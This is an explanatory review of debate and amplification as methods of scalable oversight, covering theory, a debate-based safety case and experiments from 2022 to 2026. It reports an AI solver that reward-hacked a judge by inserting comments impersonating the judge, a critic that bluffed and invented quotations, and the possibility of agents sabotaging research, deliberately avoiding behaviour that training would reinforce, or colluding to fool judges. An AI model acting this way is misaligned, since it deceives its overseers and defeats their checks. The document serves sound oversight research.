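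Amplification has an equivalent problem, even though it involves no opponent. In the discussion of their post, Barnes and Christiano describe it as a tree that splits a question into subquestions the model doesn't know how to answer. The person at the top gets a plausible answer to each one and combines them into a wrong result. To that person the tree looks just like a good one, and the only way to be sure is to expand all of it. Barnes and Christiano thought this might significantly limit how large a problem either method can handle. Both methods were meant to let people trust an enormous argument after seeing a small part of it. Unless the obfuscation problem is solved, people can trust only arguments that are short enough to check or that still hold despite a few errors.

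### Two theoretical replies

The 2018 theorem assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a dishonest argument, which a real model can't do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the more modest assumption that people could in principle settle the question by following a fixed procedure, perhaps one with millions of small human judgments, and that an honest debater has enough computing power to carry it out. One debater, Alice, runs the procedure and commits to the result of each step. The other, Bob, runs it too and names a step he disputes. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments needed stays the same however long the procedure is. The honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation even if the dishonest one has vastly more computing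 power.

This blocks obfuscation because Alice can't invent her own way of splitting up the question. Everyone knows the procedure, so Bob can find her error by running it himself. The method also covers procedures that involve chance, which the 2018 paper had left open, as long as small shifts in the individual judgments don't change the final answer much. It can't help in the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano, where the model knows something through learned intuition and no one can write down a manageable procedure for reaching the same answer.

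In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and several co-authors proposed prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims however she likes, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one of his numbers and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

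Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He can give each step of the 100-step argument a probability of 99%, which together put the conclusion at 37%, so he has not accepted it. To win, Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, and she has no good way to do that if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

An honest Alice can run into trouble with the same numbers, even if all 100 of her steps are correct. If Bob again says 99% for each step, the conclusion again comes out at 37%. Each of his numbers is off by only one percentage point, too little for a human judge to detect. The proof that honesty wins therefore requires stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A conclusion is stable if it rests on many separate pieces of evidence and would survive the loss of several, but not if it depends on a chain of 100 essential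 steps.

Irving lists other requirements, including that Alice must know how to answer her own subclaims correctly. Without this requirement, a mathematician could restate almost any problem so that plenty of independent evidence for the answer exists. The restated problem would technically meet the stability condition, even though no debater could produce that evidence.

Prover-estimator debate is progress because it stops a dishonest debater from winning easily. But an honest debater may be unable to get a true conclusion accepted if it has no stable argument. Nobody has established how many important questions this rules out. In long proofs and safety analyses of complex software, a single error often seems enough to invalidate the conclusion, and these are questions on which people would most want help.

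### Judges who share a mistake

These proofs also need the judge to be right about the small questions at the end. Random errors are manageable, since a developer can ask several people and take the majority answer. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 11 is right about 92% of the time. Systematic errors, which Irving discussed in 2025, are harder to handle. If a common misconception leaves each judge only 40% likely to be right on a question, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further.

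Training makes the questions people get wrong more important than their number suggests. Even if people are wrong about only one small question in a thousand, a debater that has learned which one can make its whole case depend on it. Some human mistakes are fairly predictable. For example, Ought's film-review judges repeatedly overlooked missing evidence.

One proposed remedy is a diverse jury. Jurors with different training, backgrounds and beliefs are less likely to share a blind spot, so their disagreement can warn the developer that an answer is unreliable and needs more debate or expert attention. This works only for misconceptions that some group doesn't hold. Nearly everyone misjudges very small probabilities, for example, so a jury may agree unanimously on a wrong answer about them. The developer also has to decide whose disagreement counts, which is difficult on questions of value.

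### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body where Irving was then chief scientist, tried to set out everything debate would need to make an AI system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton et al., 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and this one has four premises.

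1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays honest once the company puts it to work.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

The first premise requires what they call an exploration guarantee, some assurance that training has led the agent to try the winning strategies. A model could get stuck with mediocre play, or deliberately avoid behaviour that training would reinforce. Nobody has such a guarantee for today's neural networks. The second premise requires good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments, so it is subject to the stability condition and the problem of systematic errors. If both premises hold, the scheme achieves outer alignment in Hubinger's sense.

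To satisfy the third premise, the company would keep training the agent on samples of its work, so that growing dishonesty loses reward and training corrects it. Because correction takes time, the case also needs the fourth premise. A false result in one experiment among thousands does limited damage before training corrects the agent, but an agent that could cause a catastrophe with one action might need to be dishonest only once. The fourth premise depends on how the company uses the agent, and can be true for some jobs. The other three remain unproved. Even if researchers proved them all, the case would cover an agent doing research under continuous training, but not one controlling a power grid.

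### Irving's position in 2026

Irving left the institute in 2026 and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence. He still pursues debate but no longer relies on it alone. Resolution's founding statement lists several research areas, including the theory of how neural networks learn and scalable oversight, which covers both debate and amplification. The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. They hope to prove that, under stated assumptions about training, a training method becomes safe given enough time and data, but they don't expect to prove this for neural networks themselves. They also acknowledge that even if honest play is the best strategy, debate is useless if practical training never reaches it. This is the weakness in the safety case's first premise.

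Irving, who co-wrote both theoretical replies, said of obfuscated arguments in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He expects amplification and other methods in which models supervise models to have a good chance of running into the same difficulty once people can no longer check the work. He said current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth before their accuracy decays, while people can argue for hours, so experiments on these models may provide little evidence about superintelligent ones.

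Irving also said that a Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A human judge's strength is also fixed, so a debater that trains against one for long enough may learn the judge's weaknesses instead of the truth. Irving thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years and wanted AI development to slow down immediately, partly because the methods that work might be slower and more expensive.

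In August 2026 Irving debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. They began by stating beliefs they expected each other to reject, and the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky's first, according to gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, was that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yet he had told 80,000 Hours that no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale, and that nobody could yet prove that one would, even in a toy setting.

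## Debate between language models and the laboratories' positions, 2022 to 2026

An experiment on oversight needs questions that the judge can't answer alone but the experimenter can, which makes it possible to check whether the method worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed what became known as sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the AI, and the experimenter checks these against the experts' answers. An oversight method that helps non-experts reach expert level may also help experts get better answers than they could alone.

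Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a very simple version of scalable oversight at Anthropic. People who chatted with an unreliable model did much better than either they or the model did alone. The result showed that such experiments were practical, but it did not test debate because the model had no opponent.

Researchers at New York University found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns about long stories did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A year later, researchers there hid the story from the judge and hired half of the university's debate team to argue. Julian Michael, who led the study, recalled in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate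 did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between language models could help a judge answer questions about a story the judge could not see. The debaters produced 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. A tool showed the judge which quotations from the story were genuine.

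| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The 2018 proposal depends on the first pattern, since training would make debaters increasingly persuasive. But the comparison overstates debate's advantage. Michael pointed out that the model judge accepted the lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time, and a judge that always accepts it scores 50% when half the consultants are wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), led by Samuel Arnesen, used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters, and accuracy still rose as they improved.

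### When the judge can see the evidence

A debater can help a judge who hasn't read the story just by quoting it. Suppose one debater claims that a character stole some money, and the other quotes the line in which she earns it. The judge only needs to compare the claim with the quotation. If the judge has already read everything, the debaters can only point out what it overlooked or explain a step it got wrong, and the judge has to be able to follow the explanation.

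Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and with a judge working alone on nine tasks at Google DeepMind. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat a judge working alone when only the debaters could see the source article, though a judge that could read the article did better. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over a judge working alone. Part of the earlier gain had therefore come from giving judges evidence they lacked. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judge models had little training in judging, since developers mostly train models to answer questions directly.

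They also let models choose which answer to defend. The judge believed a lone consultant equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong, so rewarding consultants for convincing the judge would reinforce their mistakes. With an opponent present, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones.

### What a critic adds

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what distinguishes the judges that debate helps. A model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. A critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the two then argued. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the first model defended its solution without a critic. This baseline was fairer than the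 earlier ones because nobody told the model which answer to defend.

The study measured judges by macro-F1, the average of their scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The last two columns below give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
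|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. The three that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could account for some of the pattern. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary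 by the same team, reports gains for the same three pairings in mathematics too.

Debate helped mostly by making judges reject wrong solutions. In the pairings where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. If the verdicts are used as rewards, reducing this error is more useful than reducing the rejection of correct solutions, because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

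Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judges in these pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For labelling a single answer, the researchers suggest a procedure that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another criticises and a third judges.

### Training with debate

Most of these experiments only prompted models to argue, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train them through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts provide the reward for another. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, here called Alice, solved competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the answers. Alice improved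 with training and soon overtook the judge, which stayed fixed.

In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the same model, Bob, first wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six votes favoured her, for example, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, to show how well she could do with perfect feedback.

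Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned judge hacking, which is reward hacking aimed at a judge. Her solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and true answers, but the gain was only about two points, and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that has to be stopped at the right moment is much less useful.

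These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so Bob can't fully explain them within the limit.

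Bob did not become honest even with the limit. He was prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for defeating Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his critiques were about real gaps, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and wrote in capital letters.

In an accompanying post of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it is acceptable for Bob, the critic, to be dishonest. The developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as a motivated lawyer would. But they admit that his tactics don't inspire confidence. The 2018 paper expressed the hope that training agents to win would make them honest. In this case, the training improved the answers but also taught Bob to bluff.

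Part of the difficulty lies with the judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob, the critic, for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it well, but he improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may be able to identify the correct verdict and still fail to convince a judge that is inconsistent or rarely changes its mind.

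A concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems had less encouraging results. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues say the results differed partly because the model given the easier problems had nearly mastered them before training began. The critic in their own experiment also spoke last, so speaking last can't fully explain the difference. The two experiments used different models, judges and length limits, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

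### A trial with 507 people

The 2018 question was about people, not mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with five conditions and 507 participants recruited online. The questions covered scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

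Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong about two times in five. Among those who read a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start lower, so its 16-point rise overstates the advantage of debate. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are a fairer comparison, and guessing would give 50%.

Pooling judgments improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. This somewhat supports the earlier proposal to use juries, although the gain came from counting votes rather than deliberation.

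Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had fewer mistakes for debate to correct. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about a topic, so that their accuracy started near 50%, as the human judges' had. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points, but three other large models barely changed. Following such an instruction may not be much like holding a mistaken belief.

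*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could check AI safety research for sabotage, a task close to the intended use of both debate and amplification. The results were also weak. Debate added little or nothing to a lone judge, and splitting the work among many agents gave a lead that was within noise.

### OpenAI: critiques and weak-to-strong generalization

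OpenAI published both 2018 proposals, but its later oversight work took simpler forms. In 2022 its researchers found that model-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries, and in 2024 they found the same for code written by models. The models sometimes invented problems in their critiques. Elasky and colleagues recount that in the 2022 work, larger models' answers were harder to criticise, but larger models were also better critics, which gave a reason to expect critiques to remain useful.

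A critique can be seen as the shortest possible debate, with one answer and one objection. Google DeepMind's main training experiment had this form. It counted as a debate because its two players, Alice and Bob, trained against each other, whereas the critic in OpenAI's studies helped a human reviewer.

The evidence on whether that joint training matters is mixed. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. They also cite a 2026 experiment that imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the best. In that experiment, adding a critic raised accuracy, but optimising the critic raised it little further.

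Further turns should matter when the judge can't tell whether the critique is right. The judges that improved in Elasky's study could usually check the critic's objection, and rebuttals made no difference to them. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, a rebuttal from Alice made its verdicts more reliable and Alice more accurate. The 2018 argument for debate relies on many turns that narrow a dispute to something small, as in the prime-counting example. None of these experiments tested that, so they show that critiques are useful but are weak evidence on whether long debates can settle questions far beyond the judge's ability.

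OpenAI's other line of work, weak-to-strong generalization, dates from 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a test of whether a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor after training on the supervisor's labels. Debate and amplification try to make the feedback more accurate, while weak-to-strong generalization accepts flawed feedback and relies on the strong model to learn the intended task instead of copying the supervisor's errors. The danger, which Christiano described, is that the model learns to report what a person would say rather than what is true. In 2025, other researchers combined debate with weak-to-strong generalization by using arguments from strong debaters to train a better weak supervisor.

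OpenAI did not adopt any of these methods as its plan. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the company had no public alignment agenda that year and had not named a successor to its Superalignment team. Much of its published safety work by then was about monitoring models' written reasoning and training models to reason about safety rules.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

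Google DeepMind has made the clearest commitment to debate. It calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight", and its team of that name ran the 2026 training experiment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that many tasks, such as open-ended research or writing maintainable code, have no automatic test of success, and that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to read each time. They therefore expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, and they want debate to make those judgments more accurate.

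Unlike in the 2018 paper, people would write the rules of the debate, audit samples and revise the rules, while a model picked the winners. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, like Irving, suspect that strong training against any fixed judge will find the judge's flaws unless something else counteracts this. They think debate's main safety benefit is to stop models from being rewarded for small cheats, such as altering the tests for a program, that could grow into a general habit of ignoring what users want. They don't offer debate as protection against models that are already misaligned, since two such models could collude to fool the judge. They next aim to try debate on tasks without clear answers and to reduce hacking by the critic.

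Anthropic has also worked on debate. After its 2022 sandwiching study, it reported promising results in 2023 from training both debaters and judges on the hidden-story task, and several of its researchers worked on the study by Khan and colleagues. By 2025 it had a Scalable Alignment team under Jan Leike, who had led the recursive reward modeling paper at DeepMind and co-written OpenAI's work on critiques and weak-to-strong generalization. Arb Research cite several documents, rather than one plan, as Anthropic's public alignment agenda. Most of the Anthropic research they list for 2025 is about testing models for misbehaviour, blocking misuse and understanding what happens inside networks. This suggests that Anthropic had other priorities, but doesn't show that it had rejected debate.
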